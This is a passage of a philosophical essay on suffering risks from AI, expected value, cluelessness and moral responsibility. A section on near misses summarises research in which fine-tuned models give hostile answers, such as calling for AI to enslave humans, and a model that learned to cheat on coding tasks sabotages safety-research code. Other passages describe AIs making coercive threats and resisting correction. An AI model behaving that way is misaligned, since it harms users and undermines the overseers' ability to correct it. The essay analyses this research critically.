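Choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces a further error, known as the optimizer's curse. If ten projects would each spare exactly 100 victims, and their estimates are unbiased but typically miss by 50, the highest estimate will be about 177 on average. With a thousand projects, it will be about 262. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest one is usually too high. The problem is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others, because the least reliable are the most likely to be the highest. Similarly, anyone who searches through many possible catastrophes for the one with the largest expected harm is likely to overestimate that harm.

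Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) reports that Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, both proposed Bayesian adjustment as the remedy. This adjustment works if the prior is right. The beer website's average rating is known, but there is no formal reason to add ten imaginary reviews instead of one or 100. Karnofsky recalls that the site's rankings changed dramatically when it weakened its prior. Choosing a prior for work on preventing s-risks is harder because no average is known.

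Karnofsky himself makes few of these adjustments explicitly and relies heavily on judgement. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further and argues that, even after adjustment, a less reliable estimate should get less weight than a more reliable one. This intuition is common, but discounting an estimate again counts the same doubt twice if the adjustment has already allowed for everything that makes it unreliable.

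### How doubt can make a tiny risk larger

So far, doubt has reduced the case for acting on enormous stakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that it can do the reverse. When a report concludes that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe, the full probability is

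P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

In their example, the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has one chance in 1,000 of happening. The first part of the sum is about 10^-9, and the second is 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

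Assuming that only one argument in 1,000 is flawed is probably generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where lives depend on the arithmetic, dose errors affect roughly 1–2% of drug administrations. A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both fail only one time in a million, and the part of the risk that comes from mistakes drops from 10^-6 to 10^-9.

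Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth, for instance by creating a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, gave a figure of less than 10^-40 in a talk. A figure that small hardly matters if the safety argument behind it could be wrong. If the argument had one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and a disaster would then have had one chance in a billion, the total would be 10^-12. That is still tiny, but it is 10^28 times Mangano's figure. The one in a billion is a guess, and a better black-hole calculation would not improve it, because it applies only if the calculation is wrong.

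This is consistent with Karnofsky's adjustment, since both methods pull an estimate towards what we would believe without it. An extremely high estimate of a project's value therefore comes down, and an extremely low estimate of a risk goes up. Without the mugger's word, we would give his threat a probability close to zero. For s-risks, people disagree about what probability to start from, so the possibility that an argument is wrong doesn't by itself favour either side.

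The group's reasoning about how much project A changes the risk may be flawed too. If it is, A might achieve nothing or make the catastrophe more likely.

### Cluelessness

Suppose A lowers the risk by one in a billion if the group's theory is right and raises it by ten in a billion if the theory is wrong. With a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, the expected reduction is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 in a billion, which spares 450,000 victims. With a 10% chance, it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 in a billion, so A adds 100,000 victims. If the group has no good grounds for choosing 5% over 10%, it can't say whether funding A is good or bad on balance. This problem, called cluelessness, is worse than being unsure only of how much good a project does.

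Some ignorance of this kind is harmless. Buying a pint might delay a stranger and alter the course of history, but not buying it might do the same, and we have no reason to expect either choice to turn out better. Alignment research is different because there are specific reasons on both sides, and they don't cancel just because we can't weigh them. The research could prevent an AI from pursuing goals that cause suffering, or it could bring about a near miss.

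DiGiovanni's more recent work on unawareness deepens the problem. We have thought of many of an action's possible consequences only vaguely or not at all, so a list of outcomes with probabilities leaves out much of what matters. Someone who listed the possible outcomes of her alignment work before anyone had thought of a near miss would have left out one of the main ways it could do harm, and there may be others that nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni argues that our estimates should therefore be imprecise. The group would then use a range of probabilities, such as 5% to 10%, and conclude that A is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

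A defender of precise probabilities would say the group should settle on its best guess. At 7.5%, A is the better option, with about 175,000 expected victims spared. But a slightly different guess would reverse the decision, and if nothing supports 7.5% over 9.5%, it is hard to see why the group should base years of work on that guess.

Cluelessness doesn't favour B either. Sparing 10^4 people now will affect the economy, politics and later generations in ways that no one can foresee, so if all effects count, B's long-run value is as uncertain as A's. To prefer B, the group needs a further reason to give more weight to the effects it can foresee. Many people would accept such a reason, but it goes beyond doubting the estimates.

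### Whether the stakes are overstated

The number of victims is as open to doubt as the probability. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but he does not reject expected value or the importance of future people. In his simplest model, which comes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r.

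Suppose each century of human life is worth v and carries the same extinction risk, r. Surviving this century then secures v plus a shrinking chance of each later century, for a total of v/r. With a risk of 20% per century, that is only five centuries' worth. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and removing it entirely is worth no more than one century. People who think extinction is likely therefore can't also assume an enormous future, since humanity would face the same danger in each later century.

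More optimistic models assign a higher value to reducing risk, but that value is still much lower when the risk is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If the risk per century is 0.02%, the same proportional cut is worth about five million times as much as the present century.

Thorstad thinks the best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall very low. If it fell from 20% to 0.1% after this century, survival would be worth 1,000 centuries, and cutting today's risk by a tenth would be worth 20 centuries instead of a tenth of one. He considers the hypothesis poorly supported.

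The paper concerns extinction, but part of the reasoning carries over to s-risks. Suppose the catastrophe in project A would harm 10^13 people per century and reach 10^15 victims after 100 centuries. If it had a 20% chance of ending after each century, it would last about five centuries on average and harm 5 × 10^13 people. Project A would then spare 50,000 expected victims, and its advantage over project B would shrink from a hundredfold to fivefold. Using the full 10^15 victims therefore requires a reason to think the terrible state would be so stable. One possible reason is that an AI could defend itself indefinitely, but this is an assumption about the future that multiplying by 10^15 conceals.

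### Declining to estimate is also a choice

People who act on rough estimates can reply that they often have nothing better. Discussing AI risk in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) points out that decision-makers have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. If the research group funds B because the estimates for A are too uncertain, it acts as if it believed that A lowers the risk by less than one in a hundred billion, and it has no better evidence for that than for its rough estimates.

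Price also thinks that the worse a possible disaster is, the more certain we need to be before we set it aside. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, but their rough judgement was the better guide. Price grants that his principle could seem to forbid almost anything if someone claims a big enough disaster, and he relies on expertise to screen out such claims. He adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but he is referring to existential risk, and the same may not be true of s-risks.

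The engineers also knew which action would reduce the danger, because a shuttle on the ground can't explode in flight. Waiting would have delayed the launch and caused NASA some embarrassment. The group has no such assurance that Project A would reduce the danger, and funding it means leaving 10^4 people to suffer whom the group could certainly have spared.

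## How likely are such outcomes, and can anyone's work change that?

If an astronomically bad AI outcome has a one in a hundred chance of happening, we can take it seriously without a theory of tiny probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that worries about Pascal's mugging rarely apply to work on risks of one in ten or one in a hundred, and that most people in AI safety don't think the dangers they work on are extremely remote. At one in a trillion, whether to take the risk seriously depends on how we should treat tiny probabilities, which is disputed. Tail discounting, for instance, ignores a risk that small but counts even a minute change in a 1% risk almost in full. The probability of s-risks therefore matters a great deal, but most published views on it are expressed in words rather than numbers.

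### From "comparable" to "much less likely"

In 2017, researchers at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk thought s-risks were roughly as likely as extinction. Daniel argued in a talk for the center that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since they require only technology that people worried about extinction already expect. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) called the two kinds of risk comparable in both severity and probability. Sotala said in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), that some colleagues thought extreme suffering might even be more likely than extinction, though he added that this depended on many assumptions.

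DiGiovanni, writing later for the same organisation, concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *'S-risks'*, says it doesn't know how likely s-risks are, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction have a "much lower" likelihood than extinction, which is part of why it prioritises extinction risks.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different outcomes. Sotala distinguishes a future with one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people from a future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history. A very large civilisation with a serious flaw would be enough to produce the first, but most things would have to go wrong to produce the second. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, potentially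 far more than Earth has seen so far, but still considers outcomes worse than extinction very unlikely.

None of these writers gives a number. "Much less likely than extinction" sets only an upper limit. If extinction has a 3% chance, the chance of an s-risk could be one in 1,000 or one in a billion. DiGiovanni mentions two general reasons to expect a low figure: there is no direct evidence of such outcomes, and most intelligent agents want to shape the future for purposes other than suffering. But technology keeps increasing the amount of suffering an agent could cause if it had a reason to.

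### Whether many pathways add up

The main argument against dismissing s-risks is that they could come about in many ways. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that each pathway may be highly improbable but argues that the chance of at least one is significantly higher. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for example, industrial animal farming on a cosmic scale or a permanent authoritarian state could still occur. *Non-Negligible* says nobody can calculate a precise probability, but concludes that treating the total as negligible would be unreasonable.

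If the pathways are independent and have probabilities p1 to pn, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn).

With ten equally likely pathways, this gives:

| Chance of each pathway | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 100 million |

Ten pathways together are at most ten times as likely as the most likely one. If each had one chance in a billion, it would take about ten million of them to reach 1%. The argument is therefore useful to someone who already thinks a few pathways have an appreciable chance, but it doesn't show that the total is appreciable if every pathway is extremely unlikely.

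The pathways are also not independent. Many of the AI scenarios require that digital minds can suffer. Suppose there are fifty such scenarios, each with a 1% chance. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. But if they all require that digital minds can suffer, and the chance of that is 20%, the total is about 18%, and adding more scenarios can never raise it above 20%. If digital minds can't suffer, the pathways that don't need them would still be possible, though with far fewer possible victims.

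*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) counts unforeseen scenarios as a further reason not to dismiss s-risks. But we don't know how much probability to add for them, and we have presumably also failed to foresee some ways people could prevent a catastrophe.

The argument also applies only to s-risks as a whole. Taylor worried about deliberate torture, which Daniel sets aside in his case for taking s-risks seriously because he thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that s-risks as a whole have a 1% chance and deliberate torture by an AI makes up a thousandth of that. The torture scenario then has a 1 in 100,000 chance, so a researcher who is frightened of it in particular can't use the 1% figure to judge how likely it is.

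Additional pathways to a catastrophe make it more likely and also reduce the share of the risk that any one project can remove. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, avoiding an s-risk means succeeding on every pathway. If there were ten independent pathways at 1% each, completely closing one would lower the total risk only from 9.6% to 8.6%.

### Near misses and emergent misalignment

DiGiovanni's real, low-stakes example of a near miss is an accident at OpenAI, which Ziegler and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people would rate worst. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, though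 its writing stayed fluent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

The accident shows that a single mistake can turn a measure of what people dislike into a target, and that the resulting model can still be competent. But the mistake was obvious to anyone who read the output, and fixing it took one training run. A catastrophe would require a similar error to go unnoticed in a system powerful enough to stop people from correcting it. GPT-2 also had no goals about suffering.

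Experiments show a less obvious way for a model to become hostile. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user wasn't told about. They then asked it about other subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions that they had chosen in advance, the model with extra training gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

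The flawed code alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers kept the same code but had users ask for insecure examples for a class, the effect almost disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly harm its users.

Later work reproduced the effect in other ways:

- Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters.
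- Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that an internal pattern associated with toxic characters helped to produce the behaviour. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour.
- MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used a more realistic starting point in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training, then tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour.

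These results make it harder to assume that a training failure will leave an AI merely indifferent to people. They are still weak evidence for near misses, because most of the experiments began with deliberately bad examples, whereas a near miss starts from a sincere attempt to teach good values. A model that answers a question with a wish to enslave humanity does not necessarily have a stable goal, let alone one it would pursue for years. The 20% is a share of answers to eight questions and does not measure the probability of a catastrophe.

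### Conflict between AI systems

Two AIs could cause enormous suffering even if neither wanted it. For example, one AI might gain 10 units of resources whenever a rival gives in to a threat, but lose 50 whenever a rival refuses, because it must carry out the threat to keep its later threats credible. If nine rivals in ten give in, each threat is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units on average. The AI therefore gains on average by making threats, even though one in ten leads to harm that both sides hoped to avoid. That harm could be the torture of simulated people whom the rival cares about.

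DiGiovanni points out that an AI would have a strong incentive to avoid such an outcome, since a compromise would leave every party better off. Human states have the same incentive and still fight, sometimes because each misjudges how far the other will go or can't trust the other's promises. He expects these well-studied causes of war to apply to highly capable AIs too. This argument from theory and history explains how threats could fail, but not how often advanced AIs would make them or whether they would threaten mass suffering.

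Training might also make an AI vengeful. DiGiovanni suggests that training could select for a willingness to harm others, much as evolution did in humans, or that an AI could copy vengefulness from human writing. He cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which showed vengeful tendencies in 2023. But a chatbot can reproduce an angry conversation without planning to punish anyone, so the example shows only that there is vengeful behaviour for an AI to copy.

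### Malicious use

A powerful AI could cause vast suffering without malfunctioning if a cruel person controlled it. Psychologists have found that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. DiGiovanni infers that people who want to cause suffering may be unusually manipulative and inclined to seek power. If one of them established stable rule, the cruelty could continue indefinitely.

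He also discusses retribution, a much more common motive than sadism. Many people feel that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require. A dictator could act on that feeling on a scale no earlier ruler could reach, perhaps as a display of power.

There have been many cruel rulers, so this pathway needs fewer speculative assumptions about motives than the others. But we can't infer from the personality research how likely such a person is to gain lasting control of advanced AI. An s-risk would also have to involve far more victims than any dictator has had, so this pathway still depends on the assumptions about space settlement or digital minds.

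### Indifference to digital minds

As an example of a more plausible route, Daniel suggests that the first sentient AIs might be unable to communicate in written language. People might create them in very large numbers and make them suffer without noticing. An AI could also make the programs working under it suffer, if suffering guided their behaviour the way pain teaches people not to touch a hot plate. Sotala thinks that empathy restrains humans to some extent, since many people work to reform factory farming, and that an AI without anything like empathy would lack this restraint.

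Making AI follow human values wouldn't necessarily help. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that AI aligned with values that give too little priority to preventing suffering could make our present moral failings permanent. Slavery and factory farming support this concern, since in both cases people accepted immense suffering because the practice was an efficient way to get something they wanted.

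The analogy depends on the assumption that digital minds can suffer. Baumann reports that several popular theories of consciousness, including integrated information theory, allow artificial sentience in principle. That is true but makes the support sound slightly stronger than it is, because leading proponents of integrated information theory deny that ordinary digital computers could be conscious, whatever software they run. Even if digital minds can suffer, DiGiovanni says it is unclear how hard it would be to design useful ones that suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, he thinks an s-risk of this kind is unlikely by default.

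Researchers who rank AI risks have barely begun to measure this one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. One of the 24 was risk to AI welfare, but none of the ten areas of harm in the severity scale directly included AI systems as possible victims. Experts were told to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. They found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The study is therefore little help in estimating this kind of harm. Its highest severity level also starts at one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so even a perfect rating couldn't distinguish a disaster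 of that size from an s-risk.

### How unsettled the better-studied risks are

Extinction has received much more attention from forecasters, and they still disagree widely. Aird (2020) collected estimates of existential risk from AI that ranged from 0.05% to 50%, for somewhat different periods and outcomes. He warned that they weren't very independent, because many of the people making them had seen each other's figures. One of those people, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had said that he "made up" his 10% figure and would give different numbers if asked again. More recently, titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* described a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at between one in 100 billion and one in ten.

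Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, tried to reduce such disagreement with a tournament. It included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting shorter-term events, and participants were rewarded for persuasive arguments. After months of discussion, the median expert still gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, at 3% against 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues cite only a figure of about 3% from the tournament, omitting the superforecasters' much lower estimate.

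In a 2025 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the predictions that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it happened in 2025. This counts against the superforecasters' judgement of how fast AI improves, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction. Forecasters who did better on the short-term questions didn't reliably give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

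Extinction has a clear definition, but to estimate s-risks, forecasters would also have to agree on which minds can suffer and how much suffering counts as an s-risk. A range of estimates at least as wide as titotal's would therefore be unsurprising.

### Whether work on the problem makes a difference

DiGiovanni looks for work that could change the odds by identifying near-term events that could lock in a lasting state of the world, such as the rise of an AI that can protect its goals from interference. If some of those states are much more prone to s-risks than others, people may be able to steer away from the dangerous ones without predicting the following thousand years. This would reduce the problem of cluelessness, but someone still has to identify the dangerous states correctly.

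Such steering may be possible. An AI doesn't have to share all of our values to avoid torturing anyone, so preventing the worst outcomes may require solving only part of the problem of controlling AI. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks, and *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, covers the subject in an optional note. With so few people in the field, some of the best opportunities may still be available. However, people working on other problems, such as political polarisation, may already be reducing s-risks without intending to.

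The work can also make things worse. Besides the danger of a near miss, DiGiovanni notes that progress in alignment could give a malicious ruler more reliable control over a powerful AI. An AI that shared ordinary human values might spread sentient life through space without doing much to reduce that life's suffering. Helping civilisation expand so that it can relieve suffering on other planets would also give it the power to cause more. He considers research on preventing conflict between AIs more robust than alignment work.

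How much one person's work can achieve is very uncertain, partly because it depends on the total risk. As a rough calculation, suppose 50 people could together remove a tenth of the total risk of an outcome with 10^15 victims. If the total risk is one in 1,000, each person lowers it by two in a million on average and spares two billion expected victims. If it is one in a trillion, each spares two. Project B, with its 10^4 certain victims, lies between these two estimates. If the work backfires, both estimates become negative.

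Better evidence could narrow the range. Forecasters could estimate each step of a pathway separately instead of guessing at s-risks as a whole. Such steps include whether an AI gains lasting control and whether it then has a reason to cause suffering. For near misses, the most useful experiment would start with a sincere attempt to train good behaviour, introduce small realistic errors, and count how often the model becomes hostile rather than useless. Researchers could also let AI systems bargain with one another and measure how often they carry out threats, and whether more capable systems do so less often. More of the total depends on whether digital minds can suffer than on any of these questions, and there is no agreed test for that.

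## Is a researcher responsible in proportion to the expected harm?

If one person's work spares two billion expected victims, as it might when the total risk is one in 1,000, that comes to about a million victims for every week of a forty-year career. A researcher who takes these figures literally might feel that a week's holiday costs a million people, and that she will be to blame if the catastrophe happens. Taylor describes a sense of responsibility on this scale in *Occupational Infohazards*, and clinicians who see similar beliefs in patients call them inflated responsibility. But a person could also arrive there quite calmly, by reasoning like this:

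1. A future in which an AI tortures vast numbers of people counts in my decisions, although it is unlikely.
2. My work changes its probability.
3. That change, multiplied by the number of victims, is vast.
4. Failing to prevent a harm is as bad as causing it.
5. So if I don't do the work, I am answerable for a vast harm.

If the researcher's work changes the probability of a harm, expected value justifies multiplying that change by the size of the harm. It doesn't establish that failing to prevent a harm is as bad as causing it. That is a moral premise, and someone can use expected value to choose between two charities without accepting it. Calling her "answerable" adds another moral premise, since expected value only ranks options.

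### Parfit's nuclear engineer

The best argument for taking the small probability seriously comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit admits that we can perhaps ignore a one-in-a-million risk when only a single life is at stake, but argues that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore the same chance of killing a million people. Suppose every component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, engineers who ignored chances that small could expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

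Parfit had used the engineer example a few years earlier, in *Correspondence* (1981), to answer writers who thought that even utilitarians should ignore tiny chances and so have no reason to vote. He cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely contested state has about one chance in 100 million of deciding a US presidential election. The country then had 200 million people. If the better candidate would benefit each of them by $100 on average, the expected benefit of voting is $100 × 200 million ÷ 100 million = $200, which is easily worth an hour in a queue. In the letter, Parfit says only that most of us would take the engineer's risk seriously and that somebody needs to show it if we are wrong, but by the time of the book he is sure that we are right.

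The engineer's situation differs from project A in ways that affect how guilty we think she would be. Her risk recurs every day in thousands of components, whereas the research group has a single chance in a billion. Parfit thinks high stakes are enough without the repetition, but people who discount small probabilities deny this. The engineer also builds the reactor, so if it explodes, she has helped to cause deaths that it was her job to prevent. Hardly anyone would blame the explosion on a biologist who could have retrained as an engineer and made the reactor slightly safer, even though her decision might have changed the risk by just as much. The engineer example is therefore a good reason to include small chances in a calculation, but a much weaker reason to feel guilty about every harm included in it.

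### Dividing the number among colleagues

Perhaps a researcher's burden is smaller because she isn't working alone. Project A spares 10^6 expected victims, so if 1,000 researchers work on it, each one's share is 1,000, which is still far more people than most of us will have a chance to save.

Parfit thinks it is a mistake to divide a joint outcome into individual shares. In his example, floodwater is rising around 100 trapped miners, and the weight of four people on a platform is enough to raise them in a lift. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people. If all five go to the platform, each one's share is 20 lives, which looks better than saving ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the fifth saves no one by joining them and lets ten people die. A share can also understate how much a person's contribution matters. If only four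 people are available and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere, her share at the platform is 25 lives. She should still go to the platform, because without her all 100 miners will die.

She should therefore choose between projects by asking how many more people will survive if she joins each one. By this measure, each of project A's 1,000 researchers spares the full 10^6 expected victims if the project needs all of them and the others have joined, but spares nobody if 999 would do just as well.

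The difference one researcher makes to the expected number of victims is a good basis for choosing between jobs, but it is a strange measure of responsibility. A project that needs all 1,000 of its researchers might spare 10^6 expected victims. If everyone joins, each researcher can claim all 10^6, so the claims add up to 10^9. If nobody joins, no single researcher's absence makes a difference, because the project would have failed without the other 999 anyway. The individual figures then add up to zero, although the project could have spared 10^6 expected victims.

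In a starker case from Parfit, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person makes a difference to whether he dies, yet both have plainly done something wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. So an engineer who helps to build a dangerous AI can't prove her innocence by pointing out that a colleague would otherwise have written the same code. But if someone can be fully responsible without making a difference, responsibility isn't proportional to the difference a person makes.

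### Williams on what other people do

The premise that failing to prevent a harm is as bad as causing it is called negative responsibility. The term comes from Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, which he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. Williams thinks anyone who judges acts purely by the states of affairs they lead to has to accept the premise, because if only the final state of the world matters, it can't matter whether I brought that state about, let it happen, or failed to stop somebody else from bringing it about.

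He tests the idea with two hypothetical cases. George is a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and he badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Jim is a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers him, as a guest's privilege, the chance to kill one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the rest will go free, and if he declines, all twenty will die.

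A utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams doubts that George should take the job. He allows that Jim might be right to shoot, but denies that this is obvious. He thinks the utilitarian leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. On this idea, Jim is specially responsible for the one person he kills if he accepts, but not for the twenty the soldiers kill if he refuses.

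Jim's reluctance expresses his belief that killing the man would be wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to weigh against nineteen lives. The usual reply is that he would be squeamish to let nineteen extra people die because he can't bear to pull a trigger. But Williams thinks that a person who learns to treat such reactions as mere discomfort loses her integrity, in the literal sense that her moral feelings no longer belong to her. This explains why a calculation that includes Jim's distress still leaves out his objection, though it doesn't prove that his belief is true.

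The s-risk researcher's position is in some ways easier than Jim's. In Taylor's scenario, as in Jim's, someone else would cause the harm, which on the ordinary view reduces the researcher's responsibility. Unlike Jim, though, she isn't being asked to do anything terrible to stop it.

The distinction between causing and allowing can also increase her responsibility. Suppose an alignment project would spare three million expected victims but also contribute to a near miss that adds one million. By expected value, the project is worth doing because it spares two million on balance. But if causing a harm counts ten times as heavily as allowing it, the one million she would help to cause count as ten million. That outweighs the three million she would allow by staying out, so she should stay out. Expected value can't determine whether the right multiple is one, ten or a thousand.

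The distinction between causing and allowing harm doesn't remove the problem of scale either. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to walk past a drowning child, so allowing harm must count for something. If it counts for only a thousandth as much as causing harm, project A's million expected victims still count as much as causing 1,000 deaths. To avoid that result, a person has to deny that responsibility grows in proportion to the number of victims. I think most of us do deny this. We would think very badly of a driver who knowingly took a small risk of killing ten people, but we wouldn't think a hundred times worse of a driver who took the same risk of killing a thousand.

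### What is best and what deserves blame

Parfit accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome, but he still separates whether an act is right from whether the person deserves blame for it. A doctor who gives a treatment that is very likely to kill the patient deserves blame even if it happens to save the patient. By the same reasoning, a researcher who chose sensibly on the evidence she had isn't to blame just because a catastrophe follows.

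Parfit goes further with the example of Clare, who could give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She chooses her child because she loves him. If only outcomes matter, she has acted wrongly. But the world would go worse if parents didn't love their children, so it would also be wrong for her to get rid of the love that led to her choice. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. A researcher who goes home to her family instead of working another evening could describe her choice the same way.

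Her defence is weaker than Clare's. It works only if one of the best sets of motives she could have includes ordinary love and wanting weekends off. If each week of her work really does reduce the expected number of victims by a million, it might be better for the world if she cared about nothing else.

Parfit makes another point that applies whatever her motives. If we should judge everything by its effects, we should judge remorse that way too, so a person should feel remorse only when feeling it makes things better. Suppose guilt drives a researcher to work so hard that she gives up after four years, when she could have worked at a steadier pace for forty. Even if she did twice as much each year, she would get only a fifth as much done overall, so by the same standard that made her feel guilty, she shouldn't have felt guilty.

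Williams also notes that the responsibility he attributes to consequentialists is modest and comes simply from being able to think about what one ought to do. In this sense, the researcher is responsible for the catastrophe if she ought to consider it when she decides. This is a much weaker claim than that she will be to blame for it, and expected value supports only the weaker claim.

### How much anyone can be asked to do

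A theory on which each week off adds a million victims never permits a researcher to take one. Parfit reaches a similar result about money. Because most rich people give very little, it would be better if he gave away almost all his income. Even after he had given away nine-tenths, part of the remainder would do more good for the very poor than for him.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie called this sort of morality "the ethics of fantasy", because hardly anyone would live by it even if everyone believed it. Parfit replies that this would be a good objection if morality were something we invented. On other views, we can hope that the true morality is one we could live by, but we can't assume it.

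He takes more seriously the complaint that it is unfair to ask one person to give up most of what makes her happy because others do nothing. A theory he calls Collective Consequentialism would ask each of us to give only the amount that would be best if everyone gave it. If preventing s-risks took 2,000 person-years of work every year, and a million people were able to do it, each would owe less than a day a year. A researcher who had already worked for a year would have done far more than her share, so the theory would allow her to take a holiday.

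But if the other 999,999 people do nothing, nearly all the work remains undone. Parfit warns that fair-share theories can be disastrous because people who follow them ignore what will actually happen. The fair share is more convincing as a limit on blame than as a guide to what would help. The researcher can admit that another year's work would be valuable and still deny that she wrongs anyone by not doing it.

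### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Thinking in terms of "my" million victims also changes what a person is trying to achieve. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes wanting the world to be better from wanting to be the one who improves it. In its simplest example, Abdullah and Jacinta see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants the rescue to be hers. By the same reasoning, a researcher who cares about the victims should be pleased to lose a job to someone who would do it better.

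Greaves and colleagues also imagine Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe because he would then save more people. Nobody who cared only about the townspeople would share that hope. A researcher whose sense of purpose depends on how many people she might save could likewise be disappointed to learn that s-risks are very unlikely, even though that would be wonderful news.

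When several people each want to have made a difference, they can do unnecessary harm. Suppose Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project is certain to save two lives but does harm equivalent to losing a tenth of a life. A risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and if both choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Each hates the thought of having saved nobody, so both choose safe projects. Together they save four lives and do harm equivalent to losing a fifth of a life. If both had chosen risky projects, they would have saved four lives and done no harm.

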